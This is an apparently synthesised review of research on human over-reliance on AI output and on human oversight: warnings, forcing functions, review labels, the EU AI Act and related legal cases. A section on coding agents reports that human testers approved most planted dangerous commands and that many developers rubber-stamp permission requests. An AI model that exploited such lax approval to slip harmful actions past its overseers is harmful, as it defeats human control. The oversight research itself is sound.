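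Participants first judged whether the work was ready. One group then simply clicked a button to continue. A second group answered questions about what the AI must have assumed in choosing a particular step of the plan. A third answered questions about which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth answered both sets. Everyone then judged the work again.

Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their preferences again did not match what worked best. Asking both sets did not seem to add any benefit and may have made things worse.

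This extends the case for forcing beyond choices between fixed options, though it isn't a direct replication of the meal experiment. As in many studies of over-reliance, there was little opportunity to find out whether the questions also made people reject good work, because three of the five plans contained a planted error and one of the two sound plans was for a very simple warm-up task.

The implicit answer in Bo and colleagues' experiment was also a form of forcing, and it backfired on the jars. It may be easier to question assumptions than to complete a missing calculation. The comparison is also a tougher test than it looks, because Bo and colleagues had all participants answer alone first, which was one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Their control group had therefore experienced some friction too.

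### Telling people where a model fails

If users know which tasks an AI does badly, they can limit their doubts to those tasks. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items. A simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only three of ten from groups on which it often failed, such as very short reviews or similar-looking woodpeckers. For each of those ten items, some participants saw a note giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of item.

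People with both AI and notes were more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and birds, but not on the satellite images. They were not clearly more accurate overall than people with AI alone in any of the three tasks. The notes clearly helped people correct the AI's mistakes in only one of the six difficult groups, the woodpeckers. Blanchard and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say the notes improved error detection and appropriate reliance across three domains. The notes did not clearly change people's trust ratings either.

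Such a note can be hard to use, as the hotel reviews show. Each review was either genuine or fake, and the AI correctly classified only 20% of those with more than three exclamation marks. Reversing its answer on these reviews would have been right 80% of the time, yet the notes did not clearly improve people's accuracy on them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

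### Why teaching failure patterns often disappoints

To put a note beside an answer, someone must know in advance that the question is difficult. Teaching people general patterns lets them recognise difficult questions themselves. Mozannar and others (2023) taught people the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this did not improve their accuracy on exam-style questions answered with its help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

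Stringham and colleagues tested whether a model's errors follow patterns worth teaching to users by looking for kinds of question that it got wrong at least a third of the time. On a set of school maths problems, they found five such kinds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, and one for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. A user who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still be exposed to most of its errors. If this holds for other models, there may be less to teach users about better models, and users would have to relearn the patterns whenever a new model failed on different kinds of question.

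Finding the patterns automatically was harder. Stringham and colleagues used a language model to rate how well generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method Mozannar and others had used scored at most 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important, so the participants in Mozannar's study may have learned from poor material. Giving a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored nearly 4 in some cases.

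The choice of outcome also mattered. The earlier teaching had not improved accuracy, but it seems to have worked on a different measure. Stringham and colleagues repeated it with the same automatically generated patterns, but asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question instead of asking them to answer it. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting whether the AI would be right, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

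Both results can be true, because a person may know that the AI is likely to get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it themselves. Avoiding the AI can even lower accuracy, since a model that gets a third of certain questions wrong may still do better on them than the user alone. Predicting failures is a fair test of what people have learned about the AI, but not of whether they will make better decisions.

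The 20-person study gives only limited support for teaching. It had no untaught comparison group, and participants judged the same questions before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after crowdworkers in a pilot struggled with the instructions. Teaching also sometimes misled them. After teaching, their accuracy in predicting the AI's performance rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people applied some of the patterns where they didn't fit.

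### Better judgement or just less acceptance?

| Intervention | What changed | Did people get better at separating right from wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Less unhelpful advice followed on the LSAT | Probably on the LSAT, but not on the jars |
| Highlighting (Bo and colleagues) | Less unhelpful advice followed on the LSAT, and perhaps less helpful advice | Little sign of it |
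| Implicit answer (Bo and colleagues) | Less unhelpful advice followed on both tasks | Perhaps on the LSAT, but not on the jars |
| ChatGPT warning (Kıyak and colleagues) | No clear change | Not tested, because the cases were ambiguous |
| ChatGPT warning (Spearing and colleagues) | No clear change | Not tested, because there was no accurate article on the subject |
| Forcing, meal choices (Buçinca and colleagues) | Fewer wrong suggestions followed | Somewhat, but overall accuracy did not rise |
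| Questions about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Less over-reliance on faulty plans | Hard to tell with so few sound plans |
| Notes on AI accuracy (Cabrera and colleagues) | More AI mistakes corrected in one group of birds | Only for that group |
| Teaching failure patterns (Stringham and colleagues) | Better predictions of the AI's performance | Yes in predictions, but not tested in decisions |

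The more encouraging results for judgement come mostly from tasks that gave people something to reason with, such as the text of a logic question or the photograph of a meal. The applicant has nothing similar, so a disclaimer or a 30-second wait might make her doubt 15 March, but she still wouldn't know that the deadline is 1 March. A warning that the chatbot often gives last year's deadlines, with a link to the current notice, would give her a specific reason to check and a way to do it.

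She would also see a disclaimer under every answer, including the correct ones. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as they do with repeated false alarms, but their participants saw it only four times.

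## What does human oversight do to trust?

A university worried about wrong deadlines could have an admissions officer approve the chatbot's replies before applicants see them. It could also make the applicant the reviewer by having the chatbot ask her to confirm a deadline of 15 March before adding it to her calendar. This gives her the decision, but she may confirm the date without checking it.

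### When someone else has reviewed the answer

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) reports two experiments on AI-generated investment research. The first used the same report with four source labels: a human, a "black-box" AI, a "glass-box" AI and a human-supervised AI. The labels made only a small difference to how credible people found the report, and none to how they invested. People found the report least credible when it was labelled as coming from a human-supervised AI.

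The second experiment tested five beliefs that might explain why a source seems credible. The strongest explanation was the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". This result comes from a mediation analysis, which tests whether a label changes a belief and whether people with that belief find the report more credible. Credibility may instead cause the belief, since someone impressed by a report may assume a competent person checked it.

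These results are compatible if readers didn't take "human-supervised" to mean a competent review. The phrase alone doesn't specify who the supervisor was, what they checked or whether they could reject the report, and it may remind readers that AI needs supervising. The differences were small, so the low score is weak evidence that supervision reduces trust, but it does show that merely mentioning a human doesn't reliably increase it.

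Human involvement had a clearer effect in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment decisions. People relied more on advice from a human working with an AI than on advice from an AI alone, which left them financially better off. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* attributes the greater reliance to a "peripheral cue", a feature that makes advice more appealing but is unrelated to its quality. An expectation of better advice didn't seem to explain it. The same cue might also lead people to follow bad advice.

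In-Mind's psychology article *Human oversight of AI* lists other reasons why adding a person may increase trust. People may believe that an overseer can prevent bad outcomes. They also tend to think humans are better at making subjective judgements, showing empathy and considering individual circumstances. An applicant asking for an extension after an illness might therefore care more about human review than one who only needs to know a date.

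### Labels on AI-written news

News readers are somewhat more comfortable with AI-produced news when people share the work. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites survey results in which 19% were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news made by a mixture of humans and AI. Most people weren't comfortable with either, and human involvement doesn't necessarily include a careful review.

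*More Human or More AI?* (2026) cites research in which "AI-generated" labels made people less likely to believe or share headlines, because they assumed that no human had been involved. Adding details about human review does not always solve this problem. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, discusses an experiment with 34 news readers in which detailed notices about AI use and human oversight lowered trust. One-line labels did not lower trust, but they left readers searching the article for signs of what the AI had done.

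It is hard to tell whether mentioning human review lowered trust, because the notices differed in other ways too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested detailed notices and one-line labels. One detailed notice included the sentence "All content was reviewed, edited, and approved by a human journalist before publication." It also listed what the AI had helped with, including structure, language and fact-checking suggestions, and gave an address for reporting errors. The matching one-line label mentioned only that an AI tool had added an extra layer to the editing. Readers of the detailed notice may have lost trust because they learned how much the AI had done, or because the request to report errors made them expect errors. To isolate the effect of human review, researchers would need to compare two notices that differ only in the sentence about the journalist.

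Readers still want AI use disclosed even when people have overseen the work, according to *More Human or More AI?*. Readers in the study Prajod discusses suggested details that open on request, a graphic showing how much of the work AI did, signals that cover a whole news outlet, and labels for articles made without AI.

A label that changes ratings may also leave people's beliefs about the subject unchanged. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Labels saying that an AI or a human expert wrote the messages did not change how persuasive they were, though most participants believed the labels. Similarly, in the investment experiment, the labels slightly changed credibility but not what people did with their money.

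### When an AI corrects a human adviser

An AI can also oversee a person. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested the fictional AI Theta, had 157 people play a student choosing courses with an adviser. Participants saw the conversation as a series of screenshots and could not check the advice themselves.

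In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic alert from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who saw the adviser miss the problem rated the adviser as less expert, less honest and less caring, and were less willing to use the adviser again. Catching the mistake did not clearly increase trust in the AI.

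Kim and colleagues conclude that people continue to hold the human adviser responsible. That is plausible, but they measured trust rather than responsibility. The AI never made a mistake in any version, so people may have trusted it about equally whether or not they saw it correct a mistake. The adviser seemed to lose the least trust when the AI raised the alert automatically and the most when there was no AI, but the groups averaged only about 26 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

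The clearer finding is that people trusted the adviser less when they saw a mistake, even though somebody corrected it before it did harm. This is a problem for organisations that want to show their oversight. If the university's chatbot displayed "corrected by an admissions officer: 1 March, not 15 March", the applicant would have the right date and good evidence that someone was checking. She might still trust the chatbot less than one that had shown her an unreviewed date.

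### When the user is the reviewer

Some systems need the user's approval before they continue. Islam, Sami and colleagues built one called CoSLR, which they describe in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026). It is for systematic literature reviews, which gather and summarise the research on a question by a documented method. The user has to approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and approve the final report.

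Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers, used CoSLR for about 15 minutes and then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale of 1 to 5, 22 people (35%) gave a 4 or 5, 22 gave a 3, and 19 gave a 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust it more, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

Islam and colleagues argue that checkpoints don't guarantee oversight, since users can pass each one with a single confirmation. Their survey can't show how often people do so without checking. Some participants may have taken the word "additional" in the survey to mean checks beyond those CoSLR already required, in which case a high rating could reflect confidence in their own review. The researchers didn't record whether anyone checked the reports or assess how accurate the reports were. They also didn't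 test a version without checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the checkpoints raised or lowered trust. About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene, which suggests that many weren't trying to avoid the work.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested whether correcting a system gives users a better idea of how accurate it is. Its three experiments used systems that classified images or text rather than generating them. Each system was right 80% of the time throughout, and people estimated its accuracy after each of three rounds.

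In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. In the other two experiments, 144 and 94 people judged whether a system had correctly identified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the answers, and some also changed the list of words the system had used as evidence.

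The paper's abstract reports that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy on the face task, but the results of the first experiment don't support this well. Redrawing boxes had no significant effect on either measure, though the effect on perceived accuracy was close to significant (p = 0.050). It did make people more likely to think the system had got worse. Everyone in that experiment gave some feedback, so it can't show the effect of giving none. In the text experiments, feedback had no clear effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

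The clearest change was that people came to think the face detector was getting less accurate and the text classifier more accurate, although neither system had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that missed faces are obvious errors that wear down trust, whereas people gradually come to accept a system's choice of relevant words. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. Repeated reviewing did not keep people's estimates of accuracy stable, and a reviewer who thinks a system is improving has a reason to check it less.

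### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and changing code. Many agents ask the user to approve certain actions before taking them. A careless approval can let the agent delete data or expose a password before anyone has seen the finished work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they do object when there is something substantial to judge. But they may reject a plan because they would rather do the work differently, not because they have spotted a danger.

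Anthropic therefore had a research company test 1,053 paid testers with a request that was clearly dangerous. The testers knew the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands:

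| | Automatic checker blocked it | Automatic checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed the commands alongside the checker, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of them, hardly more than the checker alone.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the checker. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted file wouldn't have been their loss, so developers protecting their own work may do better. The comparison also doesn't include how many safe commands the testers and the checker would each have blocked, and a checker can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall.

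*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. They could also set rules in advance, but for most rules they chose to have the agent ask them each time, so they still made the decision at the moment when they were likely to approve the action.

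Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful review defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

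Saving attention for risky requests would be a sensible response to so many interruptions, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The paid testers' results suggest this may work less well than people think, because their dangerous command was the kind of request that needed careful checking. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands may not read far enough to notice that the next one is different.

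Careful review of an agent's code doesn't seem to carry over to its actions either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, from accessing the internet to reading passwords and other secrets. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who compared the code line by line before and after the agent's changes reported approving destructive commands without close review less often.

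Developers who knew about the risks of agents tended to be less careful when approving their actions. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may run into more problems, so the finding doesn't mean that hearing about accidents makes people careless. But it does give some reason to doubt that awareness of the risks is enough to make people review actions closely.

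### From approving every step to stepping in

Users who have worked with an agent for longer tend to approve fewer of its actions by hand. In an Anthropic study of usage data, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the share was over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times.

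Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text. They may have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be an improvement if it saves attention for real problems, but it comes too late for actions that can't be undone. The figures also compare different people, and those who distrusted the agent from the start may have given up long before their 750th session. Settings may explain part of the change, since Claude Code originally required manual approval by default and users had to turn it off.

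### Can oversight create false assurance?

Critics of "human in the loop" systems argue that a weak review can be worse than none. People who believe someone has checked an answer have less reason to check it themselves, so errors the reviewer misses are more likely to go unnoticed. Resilient Cyber makes a similar argument about approval requests, which look like a safeguard even when users click through them.

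The earlier example of a one-minute check shows when this would happen. Suppose again that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, that each error costs the applicant an hour and that her check finds 80% of errors. An admissions officer now corrects some of the answers before she sees them:

| What the officer does | What the applicant believes | Does she check? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
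| No review | There is no review | Yes | 1% of answers |
| Corrects 80% of errors | The officer corrects 80% | No | 1% of answers |
| Corrects 14% of errors | The officer corrects 80% | No | 4.3% of answers |
| Corrects 14% of errors | The officer corrects 14% | Yes | 0.9% of answers |

The 14% is roughly the testers' catch rate, borrowed from a very different task. When she overestimates a weak review, more than four times as many errors get through as with no review. If she knows how weak it is, it helps a little, so the harm comes from her overestimating it. A good review doesn't reduce errors in this example either, but it saves her the minute that checking takes.

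How often this happens depends on whether people trust reviewed answers more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Human involvement increased reliance in the field experiment on investment advice, but the "human-supervised" label did not increase credibility and detailed news notices lowered it. None of these studies recorded whether people checked less because they thought someone else had done so, which is what the critics worry about. One worker in the earlier survey by Lee and colleagues did leave verification to others on the team, but they may have done it well.

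Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from poor reviewing conditions, and that people can review well if they have time, knowledge and the authority to reject the output. Some evidence supports this. The testers' catch rate was lower after a long run of requests, and users often reject plans, which come less frequently and give them more to judge. In the earlier experiment on writing plans, questions about an AI's assumptions reduced over-reliance. Islam and colleagues suggest reserving demanding checks, such as opening a cited source, for the stages where a missed error would do the most damage.

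A reviewer with all three advantages may still lack the motivation to check. Reviewing every reply also takes a lot of staff time. An officer who approves 400 replies in an eight-hour shift has about 70 seconds for each, enough to compare a date with the official notice but not to check a page of visa advice. A university could review only answers about deadlines and fees and tell applicants which ones an officer has checked, so that they know more accurately when they still need to check for themselves.

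### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that decides whom a university admits. A chatbot that only tells applicants about deadlines would probably not count as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article specifies that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system.

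Awareness is a modest aim, since general warnings achieved little in experiments and developers who knew of problems often approved actions without close review. Article 26 goes further by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of what defenders of oversight ask for, though it doesn't explicitly mention time.

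Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them. They would then apply to uses such as admissions from December 2027 at the latest.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. *More Human or More AI?* points out that readers still want to know about the AI. If the review is only a formality, they get neither the disclosure nor the protection meant to replace it, though someone can still be held accountable for the text.

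### Who is responsible for unchecked output?

In the two court and tribunal cases mentioned earlier, the people or company that passed on an AI's mistakes had to answer for them.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and wrote a filing that cited cases it had invented. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the cases, although he had the legal knowledge to find the problem and the authority to withhold his signature. The New York federal court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. It also counted heavily against the lawyers that they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

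The passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) had no such duty to check. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow this. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia still found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

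The lawyers owed care to the court and their client, whereas the airline owed it to its customer. Neither could pass the responsibility on to the software. If the university's own chatbot gave the applicant the wrong deadline, she could make much the same argument as Moffatt, though the ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere and a refund is easier to award than a lost year. Her argument would be weaker if the date came from a general-purpose chatbot, because the university would never have told her it was 15 March.

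## Do expertise and AI literacy protect users?

An admissions officer who saw the chatbot's reply to the applicant would know at once that 15 March was wrong. A friend who studies computer science might not notice the error, but would know that a chatbot can cite an "official notice" that doesn't exist. Another friend, who has used the same chatbot all year, might know that it tends to get dates wrong, or might just feel that it has always been reliable.

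The officer knows the subject, the first friend knows how AI works (usually called AI literacy), and the second knows a particular tool. These kinds of knowledge could affect checking in different ways:

| Knowledge of | Scepticism | Cost of a check | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Higher when an answer conflicts with known facts | Lower, because the user knows where to look | Higher |
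| How AI works | Higher for risky kinds of content, even if nothing looks wrong | Much the same | Higher if it leads the user to an independent source |
| A particular tool | Higher or lower, depending on past results | Somewhat lower with practice | Much the same, or lower if attention slips |

### Tutors who follow AI less

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise credits the student's effort, unlike a bare "good job". GPT-4 labelled each example, and the researchers chose the examples so that 80% of its labels were right. Participants worked through five rounds, one without AI and four with different versions of its advice:

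| What participants saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong: tutors | Wrong when the AI was wrong: others | Wrong when the AI was right: tutors | Wrong when the AI was right: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and written reason | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
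| Label, highlighting and reason | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

When the AI gave only a label, tutors over-relied on it less than the other participants did (66.0% against 75.5%). There was no clear gap between the groups without AI, or when the AI added only a written reason to the label. These results don't show that written reasons cancel out expertise, because the gap was 12 percentage points when the AI gave both a reason and highlighting, and each person saw only four wrong labels per round.

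Tutors also rejected more of the correct labels. With the label alone, sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from these averages, was about 0.4 in both groups, so the tutors were less willing to follow labels but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. That caution seems to have lowered their accuracy. They judged 70.3% of the examples correctly, compared with 74.2% for the others (p = 0.097), and neither group matched the AI's 80%. If both groups behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the tutors would outperform the others only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

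One reason may be that the tutors knew no more about the subject than the other participants. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%. Everyone had also just taken a short lesson on effective praise. The tutors were 17 years younger on average, too. The experiment may therefore show more about how people who think of themselves as experts treat advice than about the effects of subject knowledge.

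### Experts and novices with an AI agent

Longer tasks give experts more opportunity to use what they know. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a technology company a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions noted, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

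On its own, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to predict that substitute. This mistake, called label leakage, makes a model look at least 90% accurate even though its predictions are meaningless.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices by self-reported data-science experience. Experts more often broke the problem down and questioned the agent's choices. All four participants who gave the agent critical guidance at the review stage were experts. Novices more often pasted in the whole task, left the decisions to the agent and looked over the result quickly. On later questions about their own model and data, experts averaged 51% and novices averaged 22%.

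But the novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete. The seven participants who understood their work best produced 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score (p = 0.015). Two novice designers completed everything but scored zero on understanding. The time limit probably made this tradeoff worse, since the company had originally given job applicants several days for the task.

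Expertise did not reliably protect people from the hidden mistake, label leakage. Among the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices had leakage in theirs, and none of these 11 people noticed. One expert handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result, so had no chance to use their expertise to find errors.

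Participants who were more willing to delegate to AI were more confident in the output (a correlation of 0.68), though their output was not clearly more complete or valid. Because the study had only 20 participants and relied on self-rated expertise, Ma and colleagues present all these patterns as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### Physicians trained to question AI

Physicians who have studied AI have two of the three kinds of knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in summer 2025. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. The recommendations were error-free for one group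 and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

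These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points and correct diagnoses by about 37 points in the cases where they appeared.

The trial shows that physicians with both medical knowledge and AI training were still vulnerable. It can't show that the training was useless, because all of them had taken it and untrained physicians might have done worse. In a talk summary, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026) describes the better-performing group as "unassisted", but that group received error-free advice from ChatGPT. The other group may therefore have done worse partly because it missed out on good advice, not only because it was misled. Separating these effects would have required a third group without AI.

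Trained physicians can also benefit from help with individual cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial with 72 of them. Alongside ChatGPT's advice, one group saw its general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of the advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the advice.

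More experience within a profession does seem to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The inexperienced readers' results, mentioned earlier, were the worst:

| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
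|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Unlike the tutors, the most experienced radiologists resisted more wrong suggestions than less experienced ones without doing worse when the suggestions were right, so they showed better judgement, not just more caution. They still misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI gave only a category for each image. A fluent written argument might have misled them more, or it might have given them more to check.

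### Does AI literacy "recalibrate" trust?

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that AI literacy "recalibrates" trust instead of increasing it, so that people rely on AI when it performs well and hold back when it doesn't. They base this mainly on an experiment in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022), where they say lessons about machine learning made participants more discerning. That experiment predates ChatGPT, and Haritz and colleagues have not yet tested their own teaching method.

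Much of the other evidence is about how much people say they trust AI, and it is mixed. Haritz and colleagues cite a study in which AI literacy lowered trust in medical AI while general digital literacy raised it. The Edinburgh students who said they understood language models trusted ChatGPT slightly less. In the Chinese survey by Lai and colleagues, however, people who rated their AI literacy higher trusted AI more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, but the two groups did not clearly differ in trust.

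AI literacy may also have opposing effects on how people rely on AI. *Understanding dual pathways from AI literacy to AI reliance* (2026) found that higher literacy was directly associated with more cautious reliance. But people with higher literacy also found AI more transparent and so trusted it more, and this trust was associated with more thoughtless reliance. These effects could cancel out in an overall average.

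Researchers have to record what people do with right and wrong answers to find out whether literacy improves judgement. *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) reports a study that did this with 432 students on computing-related courses. The students predicted the output of 14 short Python programs with help from a chatbot. Its initial advice was right for eight programs and deliberately wrong for six. The students followed 86% of the wrong advice and rejected only 2% of the right advice. On average they made the appropriate choice 61.8% of the time, hardly better than the 57.1% they would have scored by accepting everything.

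Students who rated their AI literacy higher did no better overall (a correlation of 0.03), and neither did students with a higher need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking (0.04). Both traits mattered somewhat among students who trusted the chatbot less. In Pitts and colleagues' statistical model, a student with low trust and high literacy chooses appropriately about 4 percentage points more often than one with low trust and low literacy, a difference of about half a program out of 14. The advantage disappears among students with high trust.

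Pitts and colleagues suggest that once students trust a system, even those who know about AI may stop checking it. However, they measured trust after the task, so students who knew more about AI may have spotted mistakes and trusted the chatbot less as a result, which would produce the same pattern. An earlier study by Pitts and others, *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), found that students with a higher need for cognition and better programming knowledge relied on AI more appropriately, so the later study's null result is not conclusive.

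### What a workshop changed

A workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15 provides the best sign that teaching AI literacy can improve judgement. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended the two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Two days after the workshop, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

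| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted inadequate prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an inadequate prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group rejected more of the inadequate prompts and kept most of the good ones. Sensitivity, calculated from these averages, was about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it. But the workshop's effect did not clearly differ between good and inadequate prompts (p = 0.228), so it may only have made pupils more willing to reject any prompt. Pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are stronger evidence that the workshop helped. In the workshop group, whether pupils thought an answer was correct depended more on the quality of the prompt (p = 0.012), and that group also scored modestly higher on the problems.

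The comparison has weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. The pupils judged answers to incomplete questions. Such answers are often vague, so the pupils might not do as well with a specific false date, such as 15 March. Questionnaires about AI and about pupils' awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict what they did, which is another reason to be careful with studies that measure literacy by self-report.

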